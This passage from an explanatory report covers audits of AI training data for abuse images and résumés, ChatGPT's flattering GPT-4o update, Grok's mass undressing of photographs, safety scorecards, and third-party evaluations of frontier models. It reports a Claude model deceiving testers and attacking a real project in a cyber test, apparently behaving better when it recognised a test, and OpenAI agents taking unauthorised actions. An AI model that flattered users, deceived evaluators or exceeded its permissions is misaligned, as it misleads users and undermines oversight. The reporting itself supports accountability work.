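In 2023 someone approached the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harm, because they suspected that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material and had failed to get anyone to act. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, began a systematic search that September and published the results in December as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

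Viewing or storing such images is generally illegal, so the researchers used digital fingerprints. They sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the team viewed none of the material and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

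The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that it found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. These counts cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset because Thiel concentrated on the entries most likely to be illegal. They are also incomplete because about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, although earlier users could have downloaded the images. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. The counts do not measure how much the images affected the models trained on them.

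### Withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION took down both LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published Thiel's investigation. LAION (2023) said that its datasets held only links and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. The timing leaves little doubt that the investigation caused the withdrawal.

LAION (2024) later complained that it heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint has some force, because an earlier warning would have let LAION stop new downloads sooner, and the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data gave OpenAI 90 days' notice. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such material in their data as early as 2021.

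To clean the dataset, LAION compared it with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links and removed them without opening any. LAION called this number an upper bound and said it refuted claims that there were many thousands. But these fingerprints change completely if anyone edits or resizes a picture, so the number is an upper bound only for exact copies of images that had already been fingerprinted.

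Publishing a corrected version created another danger, because anyone with the old dataset could compare the two and see which links had been removed. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries to hide the illegal links among them. It released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, in August 2024. A second version also leaves out most sexual content. Users must state their affiliation to get either version.

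LAION urged people with old copies to clean them using the new release, but it could not force them to. The new dataset also did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that most of the harm came from models rather than datasets. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that an older version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to obtain until late August 2024, when the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Runway could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

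### Personal data in CommonPool

A separate group of researchers released CommonPool in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, with 12.8 billion image-text pairs, also from Common Crawl. They warned that it probably contained sensitive information, and their download tool blurs faces unless the user turns this off.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of the dataset. The researchers found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. To count résumés, they searched the text inside the images and downloaded 3,634 candidates, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for each person online and confirmed 168 résumés, counting one only if at least three details matched a public profile or news article.

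Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, this implies about 168,000 résumés in total (136,000 to 200,000, allowing for sampling error). The real number is probably higher, because the search was mainly in English and left out people without a public profile. Some résumés gave the person's religion, disability or children's dates of birth. Hong and colleagues also estimated that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million faces.

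People had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than 2.2 million times. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any commercial model was trained on them. But other researchers have shown that Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, so a private document in a training set may reappear in a model's output.

### What the copies reveal about OpenAI's data

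The audits of LAION-5B examined a source of training data for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, though a company may not have used every entry. Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). LAION's datasets are only replicas of CLIP's training data.

OpenAI's data probably had some of the same faults. It also came largely from the public web, and OpenAI would have had to filter it mostly by machine. Birhane and colleagues considered it "almost certain" that large companies' datasets shared these problems, and Thiel suspected that other image generators had them to varying degrees. More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's own tool for visualising CLIP's internals, which revealed a unit that seemed to respond to pornography. This suggests that CLIP's training data included some.

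The 2023 study of hateful text also compared OpenAI's CLIP with two open copies of the same design, each trained on a different LAION dataset. The researchers used each model to assign one of eight labels to each of 597 standardised portraits. One label was "human being". The other seven came from OpenAI's bias test and included "animal", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
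|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's secret dataset | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| LAION-400M | 19% | 14% | 21% |
| English part of LAION-5B | 9% | 77% | 41% |

The low figures for "human being" are partly due to the test, since people rarely caption portraits that way. The labels for Black faces are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's model and the LAION-400M copy behaved alike, but this is weak evidence that their training data were alike, because LAION had used CLIP to choose its data. The copy could have inherited the bias through that filter even if OpenAI's images had been quite different.

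LAION's datasets are weak evidence of how common any fault was in OpenAI's data. OpenAI selected image-text pairs by search query and capped the number per query, while LAION selected them by CLIP score. Even models trained on LAION's two datasets differed by 63 percentage points in how often they labelled Black men as criminals. Stanford's finding of child abuse images in LAION's data is a strong reason to check other datasets built from the web, but it does not establish that OpenAI's contained such images, since Stanford had scanned only LAION's data (Fortune, 2023).

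### Who took the criticism

LAION had to withdraw its datasets because outsiders could inspect them, while OpenAI, which had inspired the project, faced no comparable inspection. Thiel told Hendrix that his study was possible only because the data were open, and that he had expected people to blame open-source models for the result. He also said that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some respects, but that their makers disclosed less about the training. Hong and colleagues worried that their audit might encourage secrecy, though they noted that developers were already secretive.

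If developers conclude that publishing data brings only trouble, outsiders will lose a valuable source of evidence. Birhane and colleagues opposed withdrawing LAION-400M in 2021 for this reason, and also pointed out that retracted datasets continue to circulate through file-sharing sites. They preferred a licence that restricted the dataset to research. Researchers were still using it in 2025, when *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labelled the people in it to study how its biases pass into models.

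However, LAION and CommonPool deserved scrutiny in their own right, because an open dataset can harm people directly by giving anyone links to private or illegal pictures. LAION's search tool could help people find their own photographs and ask for their removal, but it could equally help a stalker. CommonPool records where each face appears so that the blurring tool can find it, but this also makes the faces easy to extract. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A closed dataset does not expose people in this way, although a model trained on it may still reveal what it has memorised.

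LAION now asks users of Re-LAION-5B who they are and strongly advises against using the data in products, but the dataset's licence still permits commercial use.

A developer can have its data checked without publishing it. LAION matched billions of entries against lists of known abuse images without looking at any, and a company could do the same and let an outside body confirm the number of matches. Birhane and colleagues proposed in 2021 that independent auditors examine companies' private datasets and publish the results. LAION has continued to release large open datasets, including 13 million hours of video, while OpenAI has never released the data behind CLIP.

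## Public outcry over GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's image editing

LAION took down its datasets about a day after it learned what researchers had found in them. Two companies also acted quickly when problems with their chatbots were publicly visible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. In January 2026 the social network X restricted image editing by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to undress women and children in photographs.

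### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they put to it. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT even supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which ChatGPT gave.

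OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's response. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Users' complaints are the most likely cause of the rollback, since no court or regulator could have acted in four days. But OpenAI might have acted without the public posts, because it was also watching its own data, including the ratings that users give inside the app. It could act quickly because it ran the product on its own systems and still had the old version, whereas a hospital that wanted to replace Epic's sepsis model faced months of preparation.

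### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how giving more weight to users' approval can favor flattery. ChatGPT drafts two replies to a weak business plan. The frank one scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and approval the rest, the frank reply earns the higher reward, 0.70 to 0.58. If quality makes up 60%, the flattering reply does, 0.66 to 0.60.

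OpenAI's automated tests before release gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered will rate a flattering model highly.

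Outsiders could not have found the cause of ChatGPT's flattery by questioning it, just as they could not have with Casper and colleagues' hypothetical flattering chatbot. The explanation OpenAI has since disclosed is its own early assessment, which no outsider has been able to test.

The programmer Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's brief first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller version that followed on 2 May. In that version OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its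 updates, but not whether it has stopped one because of a tester's doubts.

### Flattery in later models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own test, which used prompts designed to elicit them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the problem independently in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict were less willing to repair it and more convinced that they were right. Yet they rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

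The study shows that flattery was common well beyond one faulty update, and it suggests why the users in OpenAI's A/B test had not flagged a problem. It cannot show whether OpenAI's process changes worked, because it did not compare ChatGPT before and after them.

### Users bring GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get it back. The restored model was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but if the company's figures are right, it still gave flattering answers to the test prompts more than twice as often as GPT-5.

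Users persuaded OpenAI to remove a flattering model in April and to restore one in August. They were not necessarily the same people, and those who wanted GPT-4o back had reasons besides flattery to like it, such as its style or their familiarity with it. Still, OpenAI gave way quickly both times, which suggests that it was responding more to how strongly its customers felt than to evidence of harm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite renewed protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

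### How Grok's images spread

Anyone could reply to a photograph on X, mention Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. In late December 2025 users began asking it to put women and children in bikinis or remove their clothes.

The requests multiplied after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026).

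The people in the pictures had usually not requested the edits. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Almost all were replies, and 97.5% of those came from someone other than the original poster. This figure covers questions as well as image requests, but it is consistent with the many accounts of strangers altering women's photographs.

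X at first blamed its users. On 3 January, it said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, but it announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

### Counting the images

In an early count, Reuters found at least 21 cases in which Grok had fully complied with requests to undress women, as Aaj News reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh then studied everything Grok posted over 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

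Three other groups sampled images posted over a week or more. AI Forensics collected 20,000 images and used Google's Gemini model to label them. The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, analysed a random sample with the help of AI.

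| | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | People of any sex in sexual positions, in revealing clothing including swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |

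The Times applied its percentage to the 4.4 million images posted over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 3,002,712 over 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

Sampling error has little effect on CCDH's total, since a random sample of 20,000 should come within about 0.7 percentage points of the true share, or roughly 30,000 images either way. Most of the gap between the estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million probably comes from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered ordinary swimwear. The accuracy of the estimates also depends on how often the AI models mislabelled images. AI Forensics checked 100 of its labels by hand and found similar proportions,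 but a check that small could miss an error of several percentage points.

These counts don't show how many victims there were. Some people appeared in many images, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. The main conclusion still holds, because groups using different samples and methods found that between two-fifths and two-thirds of Grok's pictures were sexualised or showed people in very little clothing, and Grok produced millions of pictures.

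The estimates for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and calculated that Grok had produced more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among its 20,000. Applying that rate to CCDH's total image count gives about 7,000. The two groups covered different dates and used different definitions, and both people and software have difficulty judging age from a picture. Even so, both estimates are in the thousands for an 11-day period.

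Musk's company X sued CCDH in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the site. A judge dismissed the case, and X's appeal was still pending. The Times's separate count makes it harder to reject CCDH's result as the work of an opponent.

### X's restrictions and what outsiders found

X introduced its first real restriction on 8 January, when it limited image creation by Grok's public account to people who paid for premium features. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images, but paying customers could still make them.

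On 14 January X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal, DW reported.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the group's earlier measurement and found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This is good evidence that Grok's public account had improved, but weaker evidence that the measures X announced on the 14th worked, because part of the sample predates the announcement. X may have switched the measures on before announcing them, or the restriction to paying users may have driven away many of the people who made such requests.

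Grok's public account still allowed some sexualised edits. Conger and colleagues found that it now ignored most requests for bikinis but put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website remained far more permissive. AI Forensics, working with the magazine WIRED, found that the app and website could produce depictions of full nudity and sexual acts.

X had said its new restriction covered real people of any sex. A reporter for The Verge tested it with photographs of himself, so he needed no one else's consent. Grok undressed him in the app, on the website and through its chatbot interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

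Reuters described a larger test in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts, in some cases stating outright that the person in the photograph did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts (82%) and 29 of a later 43 (67%), according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). With so few prompts, the fall could be due to chance. The reporters chose prompts to find out what Grok would do, so these percentages do not measure how often ordinary users obtained such images.

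Reuters also tried competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and those systems refused. xAI later told a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools. Its competitors' refusals show that a company could at least block requests that Grok was still granting.

The restrictions also made the problem harder to measure. AI Forensics and CCDH could sample the public account because it posted its pictures openly, but nobody outside the company can randomly sample images that users make privately in an app. After January, outsiders could show that Grok still made sexualised images, but not how many. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X had also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, on sexual images made without consent.

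Some images remained online for months. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a WIRED investigation in June found explicit fake images of well-known women on Grok's platform. xAI removed those images after WIRED asked about them.

### Regulators and a Dutch court

Officials had reacted before X imposed its first restriction. On 5 January, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," according to Fortune (2026). Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Quartz reported that by mid-January Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, Malaysia had restricted it and the Philippines was preparing to block it.

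The day after X's announcement of 14 January, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. In February and March, it used its own accounts to test Grok on X. But Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, records that Ofcom had decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The investigation therefore covered Grok on X but not xAI's separate app, where testers had found the most explicit images.

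Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October. Ofcom had found that some accounts not verified as belonging to adults could reach pornography on X. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content but had not yet reached a provisional finding on them. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

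On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) reviewed X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. When Vergnolle wrote in early December, the Commission had still not decided the case. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week, and she questioned whether Europe needed new rules more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

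Offlimits, a Dutch support organisation for victims of online sexual abuse, got a binding decision much sooner. It went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI argued it had tightened its safeguards in January and should not be punished for what malicious users did. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* says Offlimits responded by showing the court that Grok could still turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a topless image.

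On 26 March the Amsterdam court found justified doubt about whether xAI's measures worked. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the order banned xAI from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent and from making child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X could not offer Grok on its platform while Grok could still be used this way. The penalty was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The companies also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied. This re-test had the clearest legal effect of any done on Grok, because a judge weighed it directly against the company's assurances.

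On 23 November, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and two of its subsidiaries, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (the new name of Grok's maker). According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that the companies deliberately removed safeguards to attract users and then falsely claimed to have strong ones. They also allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and gives users instructions for getting around its limits. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

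### Why the two responses differed

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt three days after the release began and started the full rollback the next day. X limited image creation to paying users eight days after Musk's post and announced a block for everyone six days later. Before the first limit, Grok had posted most of the images that the Times and CCDH later counted.

OpenAI's fix was also more complete, because restoring the old version removed whatever the update had added. But ChatGPT still flattered users, as the company's later figure of 14.5% shows. X mostly fixed the public account, where anyone could see and count the pictures, and left much of the ability in Grok's less visible app and website. Microsoft and Amazon had similarly improved on the task Gender Shades measured, while their software still guessed age poorly for darker-skinned women.

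Users could see for themselves that ChatGPT had become less effusive, but nobody outside OpenAI published a comparison of the April update and its replacement under the same conditions. OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so outsiders could no longer run it. The evidence on Grok is better because researchers sampled its output before and after the restrictions, and journalists and Offlimits independently tested it again. Their results contradicted the company's assurances in important respects.

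The large estimates could not have prompted the January restrictions, because the Times and CCDH did not publish them until 22 January. AI Forensics' first report, Oh's hourly count, and the first complaints from victims and governments all came before the 8 January restriction. By 14 January, several governments had opened investigations or begun to block Grok, so official pressure probably explains the second restriction better than any single study. Virginia and Oregon later cited the CCDH estimate in their lawsuits.

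The two companies also faced different pressure from their users. People who disliked ChatGPT's flattery were its customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to satisfy them. Many of those harmed by Grok were women and children whose photographs other people had altered, and they were objecting to a feature that the users making the pictures wanted. On 6 January X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Advertisers played no visible part in either company's response. To put pressure on X, a coalition of 28 advocacy groups lobbied the app stores that distribute X and Grok. Virginia and Oregon are asking the courts to make the companies behind X and Grok give up any illegal profits, which would reduce the incentive to allow such images in future.

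## Scorecards and outside evaluators of the largest AI developers

The complaints about GPT-4o and Grok each concerned one product, but other outsiders monitor whole companies. Some publish scorecards, updated every few months or once a year, that grade the largest AI developers on what they disclose and promise. Others test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, increasingly by agreement with their developers.

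### Scoring what companies disclose

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI released the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers picked one flagship model from each of ten large developers. They gave each company a point for every indicator, out of 100, on which it had published enough information. The indicators covered how the company had built the model, how it worked and how people used it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

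The rise in 2024 came largely from the scoring process. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. For the second, they asked each company to report on all 100 indicators, and the companies revealed new information about 17 of them on average. Another cause seems unlikely, because the companies revealed this information in response to the researchers' questions.

The 2025 test may have been harder, but companies can also lose points by releasing a new model. The researchers score a current flagship each time, so a company that described one model's training data in 2024 had to do the same for its successor to keep the point.

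### Grading safety promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers promises and conduct as well as disclosure. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used company documents, research papers, standard test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company in each area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

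| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

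The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. A C+ requires 2.3 points, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The four companies that ignored the survey also took the last four places. Their practices may be worse, but they probably also lost points by not responding, because the institute used the survey to fill gaps in the public record on matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

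The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped an earlier pledge to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In some cases, the companies had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic, which had the highest grade, was to reverse this change.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Their views could affect the grades, particularly for "existential safety", a category that includes plans for keeping AI under human control. No company got more than a D+ in that category. The reviewers' views matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

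The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It releases its models' weights, so its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. Mistral also argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a few companies that decide in private what is safe. The studies of Pythia and Llama support the point about examination. But the institute also marked Mistral down for having no published safety framework, which a company can write whether or not it releases its weights.

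Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He said more than half of them had answered it, compared with almost none at first. Answering a survey is a small change, though, and four of the five companies that answered had weakened their pause pledges. Five companies, including Meta, made a larger change by publishing or updating fuller safety frameworks. But they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, which may explain the change better than the grades do. No study has compared named and unnamed companies for either scorecard, as one did after Gender Shades.

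### How often companies respond to evaluators

A finding about a particular model gives a company something more specific to fix than a grade does. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined how companies had responded to such findings. Stephen Casper, who led the earlier work on black-box and white-box access, wrote it with three colleagues at the centre. They gathered reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

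| | Number |
|---|---:|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in them | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Adverse findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14%) received such a response. The researchers also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

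The remaining 86% includes anything a company fixed without saying why. By the same rule, Microsoft would count as having responded to Gender Shades, because it referred to the audit when it announced its new software. Megvii would not count, although its error gap fell further, and neither would Epic, which redesigned its sepsis model without crediting its critics. If companies had quietly fixed half of these 154 findings, they would have addressed 57% of all significant findings, and the public record would look the same. Companies also had less than four months to respond to the newest findings before the study appeared.

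The rule can also be too generous, because a company gets credit for documenting a safeguard even if the safeguard fails, as happened with safeguards X announced for Grok. The study therefore cannot establish how often evaluators made models safer. It is much stronger evidence that outsiders usually cannot find out whether a company acted on a finding, and without knowing that, nobody can hold the company to account for ignoring it.

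### One evaluation from test to response

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with live internet access and its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model acted deceptively and harmfully towards a real software project that was not part of the test.

The institute published its inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October and said that no harm had resulted. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked no less often. This makes it less likely that the model had innocently taken the project for part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they recognised a test.

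Anthropic responded the same month in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Northpointe and Amazon had disputed their critics' methods, whereas Anthropic accepted that the behaviour was serious. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after discovering that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's own tests and internal use. The suspension made testing safer but did not change the model. Because it followed Anthropic's own incidents, the institute's finding was at most one of the causes.

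The institute would need to run the scenario on later models, in a form they do not recognise, to learn whether Anthropic has corrected the behaviour. It needs Anthropic's cooperation to do that with the safeguards off. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model for testing in Britain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second refusal by Anthropic within a month and said that OpenAI might also withhold new models.

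If OpenAI shut the institute out at all, it did not do so for long. On 1 December, the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards turned off. Even if that is not what happened here, any evaluator that relies on a company's permission could lose it after an unwelcome finding.

### Control over what evaluators publish

In September 2026, leading developers promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

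Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. They sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

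Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports but usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

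These replies don't resolve the main difficulty, which is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, an evaluator might find that a model learned to deceive its testers because of an unusual step in its training. The company has a legitimate reason to hide that step from competitors, but if the report omits it, readers cannot learn what caused the deception. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that such overlaps had led to arguments and redactions.

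On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The story probably did not cause this, since the talks had reportedly shifted a week earlier, though Reuters' questions may have reached the company by then. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, without revealing what was cut.

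METR had already done something similar in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the full text and told readers whether it agreed with the reasons for each kind of redaction (METR, 2026). Readers still could not see the redacted passages, but they had the opinion of an outside organization that had read them.

OpenAI had more influence over an investigation at the company that August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined how OpenAI's agents had carried out unauthorised actions against Hugging Face. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand of the agents' logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing its comments.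 They said the report was missing nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified. A change of emphasis is harder for readers to detect than a deleted passage because it leaves no visible gap.

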